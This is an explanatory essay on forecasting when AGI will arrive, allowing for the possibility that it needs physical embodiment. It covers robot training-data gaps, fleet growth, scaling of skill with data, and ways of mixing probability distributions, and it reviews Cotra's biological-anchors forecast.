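Some claims about what machine intelligence requires have proved wrong. Ma and Narayanan point out that language models can pass the Turing test, so anyone who thought a machine needed contact with the world to hold a convincing conversation was wrong. People with no interest in bodies have made necessity claims too. Ma and Narayanan trace the view that intelligence is information processing to the physical symbol system hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1976), who held that manipulating symbols was both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

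Some claims have held up better. *LLMs and the ZPD* recounts that symbolic AI proved fragile and seemed to need an enormous amount of knowledge even to approximate common sense. By 1990 there was a general consensus that something was wrong with it. Critics who thought hand-written symbols would not be enough without another ingredient, such as learning, look right so far.

But a list of remembered claims isn't a fair sample. One system that does the task without the ingredient refutes a necessity claim, but if no such system appears, the claim stays open, since somebody might build one next year. Suppose researchers made twenty of these claims and engineers have refuted eight. Every settled claim is then false, so someone who looks only at those will conclude that necessity claims are always wrong. Yet any number of the other twelve could be true, so the share of true claims could be anywhere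 from 0% to 60%.

Memory biases the sample further. People repeat confident predictions that a machine later disproved because they make good stories. When a claim holds up, people tend to treat it as common knowledge and forget that anyone disputed it.

The refuted claims are also mostly about single tasks, and AI masters the easier tasks first. AGI has to do nearly everything, so it would need a body if even one indispensable ability required one. A supporter of the claim can accept that chess, conversation and exams need no body and still expect AGI to need one. This reply is reasonable, although it becomes less convincing as AI does more tasks without a body.

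A fairer record would collect the claims before anyone knew how they would turn out. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* is a small example. In 2022, 50% of respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems in language processing, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. These answers are free of hindsight, but they are still hard to score because the statements refer only to "some" important problems. One problem that did require them would make the statements true, however well language models do on the rest.

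Claims about understanding are even harder to test. In the same survey, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language, and 67% agreed if the model also had images or other kinds of data. But only 36% thought text-only tests could measure understanding, so many respondents would not accept a perfect written exam as proof. The forecaster's claim is easier to test because it is about what a system can do.

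The record is a reason to lower the probability somewhat. A forecaster whose assessment of the arguments gave 37% might reasonably lower it to 25% or 30%. Lowering it to 5% would mean treating the remembered failures as a fair sample.

### Why a range is easier to defend

All of these methods depend on inputs that the forecaster must judge for herself. If she gives the argument from causes a 5% chance of being sound, and the claim a 5% chance of being true otherwise, the formula gives about 10%. With 30% and 15%, it gives about 40%. She would struggle to prove either set of inputs unreasonable, and the pooled credences of 15%, 18%, 27% and 35% all fall between the two results. Reporting a range of 10–40% is therefore more honest than reporting 27% alone, which would imply that she could distinguish 27% from 22%.

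*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on assessing AI risk, argues that the probabilities used in risk management are often "imprecise, contested" and have to come from experts' qualitative judgements. It adds that people who have to choose anyway must work with such probabilities.

A credence below 10% requires near-certainty that text, video, simulators and human feedback can together replace everything physical action teaches, for every ability that AGI needs. Nobody has yet proved this by building an AGI without a body. A credence well above 40% requires confidence that none of these substitutes can, yet Fellous and colleagues accept simulated bodies, and AAAI's chapter on embodied AI does not call a body strictly necessary for learning about causes. Both ends of this range are judgements, and a forecaster with better evidence could move either one.

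The range covers the credences that someone could reasonably hold on the present evidence. It isn't a margin of error around some true value, because the claim is either true or false. To calculate dates she needs a single number, so she can work with 25%, the middle of the range, and repeat the calculation with 10% and 40%. If all three numbers lead to the same decision, she doesn't need a more exact credence.

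## Estimating the delay if a body is needed

To estimate the delay, the forecaster sets aside her 25% and supposes that AGI has to learn with a physical machine. The extra wait could come from the robots, a shortage of physical data, learning methods that can't yet use the data, or experience that has to happen in real time.

The machine only has to be good enough to learn with, and remote-controlled arms count.

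### Overlapping stages

Suppose physical learning will take 12 years and everything else AGI needs will take 8. If both start now, AGI arrives in 12 years instead of 8, a delay of 4 years. Adding the two gives 20 years and a delay of 12, but that is right only if physical learning can't start until everything else is complete. In an intermediate case, a robot can learn what matters only with a fairly capable model controlling it. If such a model is 5 years away, physical learning ends in year 17 and the delay is 9 years.

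In symbols, let M be the years for everything else, P the years for physical learning, and s the years until physical learning can start. Then

delay = max(0, s + P − M)

The delay is zero if physical learning finishes first. Companies that want to sell robots are already collecting data, so s may be close to zero. But somebody has to put the physical learning into a general system, and that step comes at the end and can't overlap with the rest. The developers of the most general systems may try every cheaper remedy before they conclude that physical experience is missing. P should include a year or two for that, perhaps more.

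Uncertainty pushes the date back further, because AGI needs both stages and either can be late. Suppose there is a 75% chance that everything else is ready within 12 years and a 50% chance that physical learning is. If the two are independent, the chance that both are ready by then is 37.5%, so the median date for AGI is more than 12 years away, even though neither stage's own median is. If they tend to be early or late together, the chance is higher, up to 50%. Both stages use the same computing power and many of the same methods, so the chance is probably between 37.5% and 50%.

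### Whether the robots are good enough

Roboticists disagree about whether bodies or brains hold robots back. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, leans towards brains. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the bodies are also a long way behind, because human hands have many touch sensors and very fine control, and human bodies work for decades without factory repairs. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes the founder of the robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

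Efficiency, price and repairs matter much less to someone who wants a robot for training AI than to a factory owner. A laboratory can put up with a robot that breaks down every week. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between the first robot with all the abilities of a human body and a world with 100 million or more affordable ones. Hardly any of that time should count toward the delay, because AGI could learn from a far smaller fleet.

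Touch might belong in it. Clara Collier, who interviewed the pair, reads Rodney Brooks as arguing that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a human hand feels. If AGI needs that kind of data, collection can't start until someone invents the sensors, and s could be many years. Collier also notes that other sensors might do instead, just as laser scanners in self-driving cars make up for what cameras miss. So the wait for hardware is either close to zero or long, and an average would describe neither case.

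### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of how far robots lag behind large AI models in training data comes from the roboticist Ken Goldberg's *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train those models. Robots need video paired with a record of the robot's movements, and the largest collection of that kind held about one year's worth. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be available in 100,000 years.

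Goldberg didn't mean this as a forecast. He expects general-purpose robots and hopes to live to see them, but he is less optimistic than Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect capable humanoids within a few years, according to The Robot Report. He proposed putting robots to paid work on narrow tasks, using conventional engineering where learning isn't reliable enough, and saving the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, had collected 22 robot-years of data in four years from parcel-sorting machines.

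The 100,000-year figure holds only if the rate of data collection never changes, but robots can collect data in parallel, and companies can build more of them. Ten thousand robots working half the time collect 5,000 years of data in a year. If the fleet doubles every year, it adds 10,000 in the second year and 20,000 in the third, and the total passes 100,000 early in the fifth. A fixed fleet of 1,000 robots, also working half the time, would need 200 years.

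Real fleets are already larger than that. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts installations at 16,000 in 2025. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same firm's tracking, gives more than 38,000 shipments for the first nine months of 2026. The total is about 54,000 humanoids, if none has broken down permanently.

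Most humanoids aren't collecting useful data. According to Counterpoint Research, entertainment and performance together with data production and research still took more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%. A robot that greets visitors at a theme park repeats the same actions all day. Even deliberate collection is wasteful. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that remote control ties up a robot and a person for every hour recorded, that the person often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Suppose, then, that one humanoid in twenty, or 2,700 in total, collects good data.

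| Robots collecting data half the time | Years to reach 100,000 if the fleet never grows | Years if the fleet doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 7.6 |
| 2,700 (one in twenty of today's humanoids) | 74 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 54,000 (all of them) | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The result depends much more on growth than on the size of the starting fleet, which is poorly known. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists shipment counts of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide and more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, give a still higher figure from an industry report. The highest count is about twice the lowest, but if the fleet doubles every year, a twofold error moves the date by only about a year.

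It is harder to judge whether the doubling will last. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier. Analysts at Omdia, cited by Fortune (2026), counted more than 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 and think annual shipments of advanced robots could pass one million by the early 2030s. Going from 13,000 to a million takes a little over six doublings, so the forecast implies roughly one doubling a year. But if customers find that the robots do too little, growth could stop well before that, and the second column of the table would be closer to the truth than the third.

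The target is also uncertain, because Goldberg's figure measures how much text and imagery language models were trained on, and physical learning might need a tenth as much or ten times as much. If the fleet of 2,700 robots doubles every year, it would collect 10,000 years of data in about 3 years and a million years of data in about 9. If the fleet never grows, it would need 7 years for the smaller target and more than 700 for the larger.

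### How skill grows with data

Since Goldberg wrote, companies have got around the shortage of robots by recording people instead. Workers wear cameras or sensors while they cook, pack boxes and repair things, and a model learns to predict their hand movements before it controls a robot. The start-up Generalist AI had about 31 years of such recordings (270,000 hours) in November 2025 and about 57 years by April 2026. By November 2026, Nvidia held 114 years and had published a tenth of it (O’Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). One American supplier of robot training data wants the video company Twelve Labs to analyse at least 7.3 million hours of video a year, or more than 800 years of footage, according to a Korean news article (조, 2026, *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화*).

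Robots perform better when their models are first trained on more video of people. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained versions of one model on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person human video, then gave each version the same robot training. The robot had to roll up shirts, sort cards, use tongs, unscrew bottle caps and move liquid with a syringe. Each doubling of the video reduced the model's error in predicting human hand movements by nearly the same amount. The robot's average score on the tasks also rose with each increase in video, though these scores are rough because the team tested each version only 10 to 16 times per task.

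Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a similar regularity as a power law. If D is the amount of data, the error is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D_c and α are constants that the company fits to each task. Suppose α is 0.2. Halving the error then takes 2⁵, or 32, times as much data. If collection grows by the same number of hours every year, each improvement takes far longer than the one before, but if it doubles every year, halving the error takes about five years every time. Steady progress therefore depends on the doubling, just as the data gap does.

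The company's next model, GEN-1, succeeded in 99% of attempts on simple tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% for a model trained without the recordings of people. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data. Generalist AI ran these tests itself on tasks it chose, and it concedes that other tasks fall short of 99%. It also improved its methods and computing power between the two models, so data doesn't explain all of the gain.

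The experiments in *Ego4WAM* (2026) suggest that recordings of people reduce the need for robot data but can't fully replace it, and that adding rare tasks to the training data can even make a robot worse at precise ones. One reason, according to a review of earlier work in *EgoStudy* (2026), is that humans and robots move differently. The best version of Zheng and colleagues' model needed 4 hours of recordings from a remote-controlled robot, matched to 50 hours of recordings of people doing the same things, before it trained on the final tasks.

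If AGI needed only about four hours with a robot arm, rather than 100,000 years, the claim that it needs a body would be true, but the delay would be close to zero. The forecaster has two reasons not to put most of her probability on that case.

The tests are about robots. Learning to fold shirts may not make a model better at planning a budget, and none of these experiments measured whether it does. Generalist AI says it believes written knowledge will make sense only to machines that have experienced the physical world, but the company sells models for robots and offers no evidence for this. Nobody has measured how much physical experience would improve a system's desk work.

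The other reason is that she is estimating dates on the assumption that text, simulators and video of people are not enough. If video could teach nearly all of physical skill, it would be a little surprising for the small remainder to be indispensable for general intelligence. So if AGI does need a body, physical learning probably demands more than these results suggest. Estimates of P based on today's robots are too short for this case, though nobody can say by how much.

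### Experience that takes its own time

Adding robots speeds up only the learning that they can do separately. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 years of physical experience, and 3 of those years have to happen in order because each lesson builds on the last. A hundred robots working all the time would finish in about 13 years and 10,000 in just over 3, but even a million could not finish in less than 3.

The minimum delay depends on whether AGI needs something like a childhood. If it does, a robot that never sleeps could get through the waking hours of eighteen years, at fourteen hours a day, in ten and a half years. Developers would have to do this only once, since they can copy the finished system. Under the forecaster's wording, the copies would count because they inherit the original's physical learning.

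Language models are some evidence that the minimum delay is short, because they learned from text in enormous batches, with nothing like the order in which a child meets words. But they learned without a body, and the forecaster is assuming here that this wasn't enough. They may lack the kind of learning that depends on order, in which a system tries something, sees what happens, and chooses what to try next.

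Toby Ord discusses a related lag in an interview by Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He imagines an extremely intelligent system that has just left the data centre where it trained. Like a brilliant graduate, it would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but would lack the experience that makes a good senior editor or chief executive. Getting that experience might add anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, and simulations, workplace data or a better ability to learn from few examples could shorten the lag further. But no number of copies can experience events that haven't happened yet, such as the next business cycle.

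Most of this lag doesn't belong in the delay. An editor's experience doesn't come from handling objects, and an AGI that never needed a body would have to acquire it too. If the forecaster's definition of AGI requires experienced performance, the lag applies with or without a body and cancels when she subtracts one date from the other. The delay should include only the time needed to gain slow experience of physical things, such as seeing how a repaired bridge behaves over several winters. If AGI needed that experience, Ord's 20 years would be a sensible upper figure, though records of old bridges might be enough.

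### Whether faster AI research helps

AI systems may soon do much of the research that improves AI, and some of that effort could go into robotics. Cotra's forecast relies on something like this. She gives better-than-even odds that within ten years AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died, because she expects companies to automate physical work and software in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent overall. Lee's median forecast for the same event is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20. Sustaining itself without humans is much harder for AI than doing desk work, so neither figure gives a date for AGI, but they show how much two well-informed people can disagree about AI's progress in the physical world.

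AI's help with research arrives late and speeds up only part of the work. In the example, everything else is ready in year 8, when physical learning has 4 years to go. Suppose half of that time is thinking and half is waiting for machines to move and data to come in, and that AI then becomes good enough to do the thinking ten times faster. The thinking takes 0.2 years instead of 2, the waiting still takes 2, and the delay falls from 4 years to 2.2. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave a delay of 2 years.

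Ege Erdil, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, gave reasons to expect less than that. His median estimate for automating all remote work, the jobs that people can do from home, was about 20 years away. One reason was Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, which evolution never prepared brains for, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the longer tasks that AI agents carry out. Erdil expects the advantage to keep shrinking as machines take on work closer to what brains evolved to do. It should be smaller still at handling objects, although he didn't extend the argument that far. This fits Generalist AI's finding that its smallest models stopped improving as it gave them more physical data, while larger ones kept learning. The company suggests that physical common sense needs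 more computing than abstract reasoning does.

Erdil's other reason was that research needs experiments as well as ideas. If AI multiplies the amount of thinking while computing power and data stay much the same, progress soon stalls for lack of experiments. He gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power. This limit affects robotics more than software, because robotics experiments involve machines that can't be rushed.

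These are good reasons to doubt a dramatic speed-up in robotics, but they apply to desk work as well. If automating remote work takes 20 years and physical learning takes 12, the delay is zero. A forecaster who uses Erdil's arguments to lengthen P from 12 years to 20 but leaves M at 8 will get a delay of 12 years, even though Erdil thinks M is also about 20.

If AGI needs a body, the AI expected to speed up robotics in year 8 won't be AGI yet and will lack whatever a body teaches. It might write excellent software and still have poor judgement about which robot experiments to run. So the forecaster should expect less help from AI in this case than if AGI didn't need a body.

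### Self-driving cars and other comparisons

The forecaster can also estimate P directly from how long similar projects took. Self-driving cars are the usual comparison. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%. That turned out to be very hard to predict, and although the cars now work, he expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless. He also cites Starship, whose delivery robots drove themselves around a university campus six years before the conversation. They seemed ready to spread everywhere but still haven't, though Lee doesn't think any major breakthrough was missing.

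Scientific American points out that humanoid robots have a harder task than self-driving cars because homes and building sites vary far more than roads do. The history of self-driving cars may therefore lead a company to underestimate how long a household robot will take to reach the market.

The history of self-driving cars probably suggests too long a delay. They took so long because a car that is right 99% of the time kills people, and because companies needed factories, permits and profits. A robot that learns by acting needs none of those, and it can drop one cup in a hundred and learn from the mistake. Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and keep collecting data.

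Data collection since 2025 is a better comparison than self-driving cars, and it went faster than expected. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about a year of data, and fifteen months later Nvidia had more than a hundred years of recorded human movement. The comparison is still imperfect, because those recordings come from people and the forecaster's case requires a machine. Self-driving cars are also a biased choice. People talk about them because they were late, and nobody keeps a list of the robotics projects that finished on time.

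She can give both comparisons some weight. The cars are a reason to leave a good deal of probability on delays of more than ten years, even if every separate estimate is shorter. The recordings are a reason not to treat a long delay as typical.

### Writing the delay as a distribution

The estimate for each part is a range, and some of the ranges are very wide. Here is one way to combine them, assuming that everything else AGI needs would be ready in about 8 years. The numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones.

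| Delay | What would produce it | Probability | Probability of a delay no longer than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | Existing arms and a modest amount of robot data are enough, and the learning overlaps with other work | 25% | 25% |
| 1–5 years | Learning takes a large fleet, which keeps growing quickly | 25% | 50% |
| 5–15 years | The fleet grows slowly, or much of the experience has to happen in order | 25% | 75% |
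| 15–30 years | AGI needs touch sensors or a learning method that nobody has yet | 15% | 90% |
| Over 30 years, or never | Several of these at once, or an obstacle that nobody has thought of | 10% | – |

The median delay is 5 years and the 90th percentile is 30. Someone who thinks today's results with recorded human movement will carry over to general intelligence could move 15 points from the bottom three rows to the top one. Someone who agrees with Lee about hands might move 15 points the other way. Neither would be unreasonable, and a single figure such as "five years" would hide the disagreement.

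The delays in the table apply only if everything else takes about 8 years. If it took only 4, physical learning would have less time to finish alongside it, and most of the delays would grow by up to four years. If it took 20, many of the delays would disappear. So when the forecaster turns delays into dates, she should use longer delays for the early dates in her body-not-needed case and shorter ones for the late dates.

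## Combining the cases into one distribution

The forecaster now has a credence in the claim that AGI needs a body, and a range of delays in case it does. She combines them one date at a time:

P(AGI by t) = (1 − p) × P(by t | body not needed) + p × P(by t | body needed)

Here t is a date and p is her credence in the claim. P(by t | body not needed) is the probability she would give to AGI arriving by t if she were certain the claim is false, and P(by t | body needed) is the probability she would give if she were certain it is true. Published forecasts are a poor stand-in for P(by t | body not needed), because they may already account for the claim.

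Ord and colleagues used the same rule to allow for flawed arguments. Repeating the sum for every date produces a full distribution, the mixture.

### A worked example

The example uses a lognormal distribution for the waiting time in each case. This is a bell curve on a scale where each equal step multiplies the time by the same factor. It suits waiting times because they can't be negative but can be very long. The median and the log standard deviation, which sets the spread, define the distribution. The log standard deviation is 0.9 in both cases, which puts about two thirds of the probability between the median divided by 2.5 and the median multiplied by 2.5.

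The median time to AGI is 8 years if it doesn't need a body and 20 years if it does. The earlier table of delays is based on the 8-year figure and gives a rough check on the 20. If physical learning takes 8 years plus the delay, it has a 50% chance of finishing within 13 years and a 75% chance within 23, so about 62% within 18. Everything else has an 82% chance of being ready within 18 years. If the two are independent, there is a 51% chance that both are ready by then, so the median is about 18 years. If they tend to be late together, the median is earlier, perhaps as early as 13. So 20 is on the long side, and a later test uses 13 instead.

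The example uses a credence of 20% instead of the forecaster's 25% to make the arithmetic easier to follow. The results for 25% are also below.

For a case with median m, the probability of arrival within t years is

P(by t | case) = Φ(ln(t / m) / 0.9)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below x. For five years and a median of 8, ln(5/8) is −0.47. Dividing by 0.9 gives −0.52, and Φ(−0.52) is 30%. The same steps with a median of 20 give 6%. The mixture is then

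0.8 × 30.1% + 0.2 × 6.2% = 25.3%

| Years from now | Body not needed | Body needed | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 60% | 22% | 52% |
| 20 | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| 50 | 98% | 85% | 95% |

The mixture's median has no simple formula, so she finds it by trial. The probability that AGI has arrived by 9.5 years is 57.6% in one case and 20.4% in the other, and 0.8 × 57.6% + 0.2 × 20.4% is 50.2%, so the median is just under 9.5 years. She finds the 90th percentile the same way.

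| Credence that AGI needs a body | Chance within 5 years | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 8.0 years | 25 years |
| 10% | 28% | 8.7 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 25% | 9.5 years | 34 years |
| 25% | 24% | 9.9 years | 36 years |
| 40% | 21% | 11.5 years | 42 years |
| 50% | 18% | 12.6 years | 46 years |
| 100% | 6% | 20.0 years | 63 years |

A 20% credence that AGI needs a body therefore makes the median a year and a half later and the 90th percentile more than eight years later. It lowers the chance of AGI within five years by five points. The most it could lower that chance is six points, because the case where AGI doesn't need a body contributes 0.8 × 30%, or 24%, even if AGI has no chance of arriving that soon in the other case.

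The effect on late dates is much larger. The mixture leaves a 4.8% chance that AGI takes more than 50 years, compared with 2.1% if the claim is certainly false. Nearly two thirds of that 4.8% comes from the body-needed case, although the case has only a fifth of the weight. (A lognormal distribution assumes that AGI arrives eventually, so the example leaves nothing for "never".)

### Averaging the dates instead

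Taking a weighted average of the two medians is easier, but the result, 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.4 years, is nearly a year later than the mixture's median. The mixture gives a 54% chance that AGI arrives within 10.4 years.

The difference grows as the two medians move apart. Suppose the body-needed median were 2,000 years. The weighted average of the medians would be 406 years, even though she gives 80% to a case in which AGI probably arrives within 8 years. The median of the combined distribution would be 10.7 years, the point at which the body-not-needed case reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If her credence that AGI needs a body stays at 20%, no delay can push the median past 10.7 years.

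The reason is that a median depends on how much probability lies on either side of a date, and not on how far away the late dates are. Means do depend on distance, and weighting them is correct. The two cases have means of 12 and 30 years, and the mixture's mean is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 30, or 15.6 years. (The means are well above the medians because the distributions have long right tails.)

Another shortcut is to compute an expected delay and add it to every date. The medians are 12 years apart, and 20% of 12 is 2.4 years. If she shifts the whole body-not-needed distribution by 2.4 years, this happens:

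| Method | Chance within 5 years | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 25% | 9.5 years | 34 years |
| Average of the two cases' dates at each percentile | 21% | 10.4 years | 33 years |
| 2.4 years added to every date | 11% | 10.4 years | 28 years |

Adding the expected delay distorts the forecast most. It cuts the chance of AGI within five years from 30% to 11% because it treats her as certain of a short delay, when she actually gives an 80% chance to no delay and a 20% chance to a delay of perhaps a decade or more. It also puts the 90th percentile six years too early. A company that used this method would prepare too little for AGI arriving either soon or very late.

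People make the same mistake with whole models. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post in which Ajeya Cotra released the forecast described below, complained about people who get one date from her model and another from economic trends and then settle on the average.

Multiplying the two distributions would be a different error. Multiplication is the right way to combine independent measurements of one quantity, such as two thermometer readings, but these two cases are rival accounts of what AGI requires. Being unsure which is right should make her less certain of the date. Multiplying would instead make the result more certain than either case alone, with a median of 12.6 years and a 90th percentile of about 29 in this example.

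The geometric mean of odds can suit pooling people's credences, but it doesn't suit combining rival cases, because if one case gives an outcome zero probability, the combined probability is zero whatever the other case gives. Epoch AI made the same distinction in a review of AGI forecasts. It combined five explicit models with a weighted average of probabilities, because each model starts from different assumptions and its weight represents the credence in them. For forecasters' overall judgements, it used the geometric mean of odds.

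The review also shows how much the weights can matter when models disagree widely. Eight staff members gave Cotra's model weights from 14% to 83%, averaging 50%. Her model's median was 2052, while three of the other four had medians after 2100. The combined median was 2089. Epoch AI warned that this result was sensitive to the weights, and even more sensitive to the method of combining them.

The median of a mixture can also fall where there is little probability. Suppose the two cases were far narrower, with a log standard deviation of 0.2. The body-not-needed case would then put 95% of its probability between 5.4 and 11.8 years, and the body-needed case between 13.5 and 29.6. At a credence of 50%, the median would still be 12.6 years, in the gap between these ranges, so she should report both humps of the distribution. In the running example, the cases overlap enough to form one hump with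 a long tail.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known AI forecast built as a mixture does not address whether AI needs a body. In it, Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model, meaning an AI model whose widespread use would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target overlaps with AGI but is not the same.

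She split the question into how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and when a project could afford that much, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. Nobody knew the answer to the first part, so she used the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and wrote down six hypotheses, or anchors, about what that amount is.

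The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation all nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and extrapolate how much data it needs. They differ in how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This takes between a second and about 17 minutes for the first anchor, up to 12 days for the second, and up to 32 years for the third. The genome anchor assumes the same processing power but only as many parameters as there are bytes in human DNA.

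The next table gives the weights from a summary by Epoch AI, on which Cotra gave detailed feedback. The amounts are central estimates of the number of arithmetic operations. The last two columns show a simplified calculation of how long it would take to reach each amount from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020, if effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 or 10.7 a year. Effective compute is computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it.

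| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight | Years from 2020 at 3.6 times a year | Years from 2020 at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 9 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 16 | 9 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 18 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 21 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 25 | 14 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 32 | 17 |
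| None of these, because all are far too low | – | 10% | – | – |

The six weights add up to 90%. Cotra reserved the other 10% in case every anchor was a serious underestimate. Forecasters working from a list of hypotheses can easily forget to do this.

In her own model, growth slowed later in the century, so the dates were later than those in the table. The probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

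In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra called choosing the weights the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machine learning models had always taken longer to learn a task than people do. She also doubted that transformative AI could be cheap, since somebody would probably have built it already if a million dollars were enough. She lowered the weight on the genome anchor because nobody builds models that way and similar attempts hadn't worked well. Nearly all the criticism she received was about the weights. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would work, while others thought nothing smaller than the evolution anchor would.

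Cotra tested her original weights by giving every anchor the same weight. The median hardly moved, probably because, judging by the table, it falls on the medium-horizon anchor either way. If each anchor is treated as a single amount of computation, though Cotra gave each one a spread, the running total at that anchor goes from 30% to 60% with her weights and from 45% to 60% with 15% on each. But equal weights would triple the lifetime anchor's weight, and Filan got her to agree that they gave quite different chances for the first five and ten years.

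### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2026 Cotra's forecast looked too late. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says that most AGI forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It argues that Cotra was still right about nearly everything people attacked at the time, including that progress would come mostly from computing power and could be measured in effective compute. The weights did little harm either. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The post says this may have been luck.

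The main error was in the growth rate. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, and the retrospective puts the actual figure at 10.7. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected them to improve by about 30%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, and said in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She told Filan that it was also the part people knew least about.

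The growth rate matters so much because it applies to every anchor. Raising it from 3.6 to 10.7 times a year cuts each anchor's wait by nearly half, whatever its weight. In the simplified table, this moves the medium-horizon anchor from 2041 to 2031. Changing the weights only shifts probability between anchors, and some of these shifts cancel out.

The retrospective probably attributes too much of the later correction to the growth rate. It relies on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which re-ran Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, built to include AI systems speeding up AI research. When Crox raised growth from about 2.5 times a year to about 12, the date for AI that could automate the whole economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the amount of computation needed, because he judged that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.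 That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. (His headline figure of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.) He calls the change to the computation needed the more debatable one. But Cotra's anchors were supposed to estimate that same quantity, so they may have mattered more than the retrospective suggests.

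AGI has not arrived by any definition Cotra would accept, so nobody knows yet how wrong her date was. For now, it can only be compared with current forecasts. The growth rates are firmer evidence, though Crox notes that algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than raw computation.

Cotra tested her forecast under different assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects her estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036, which were 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive ones. The aggressive figure is close to many forecasters' estimates today. But a reader who remembered only "2050" would not have known that changing a few assumptions could more than double the chance for 2036.

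The retrospective quotes a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the halving time of computing prices. The retrospective suggests that if Cotra had used a distribution for each of these inputs, a formal test would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and left more room for very early dates.

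### Testing the inputs

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time, by an amount the forecaster thinks plausible, and recalculates the result. In the running example, the inputs are her credence that AGI needs a body, the body-not-needed median, and the body-needed median, which includes the delay.

| Change | Chance within 5 years | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (20%, 20 years, 8 years) | 25% | 9.5 years | 34 years |
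| Credence of 10% | 28% | 8.7 years | 29 years |
| Credence of 40% | 21% | 11.5 years | 42 years |
| Body-needed median of 13 years | 27% | 8.8 years | 29 years |
| Body-needed median of 40 years | 24% | 10.3 years | 49 years |
| Body-not-needed median of 5 years | 41% | 6.3 years | 27 years |
| Body-not-needed median of 12 years | 14% | 13.3 years | 43 years |

The combined median and the chance of AGI within five years depend most on the forecast date for AGI if it doesn't need a body. Moving that date from 5 to 12 years away shifts the combined median by seven years. Raising the credence that AGI needs a body from 10% to 40% shifts it by less than three years, and moving the body-needed median from 13 to 40 years shifts it by a year and a half. A range of 5 to 12 years isn't extreme, given that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and Metaculus users put AGI decades apart, even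 if different definitions explain some of that gap.

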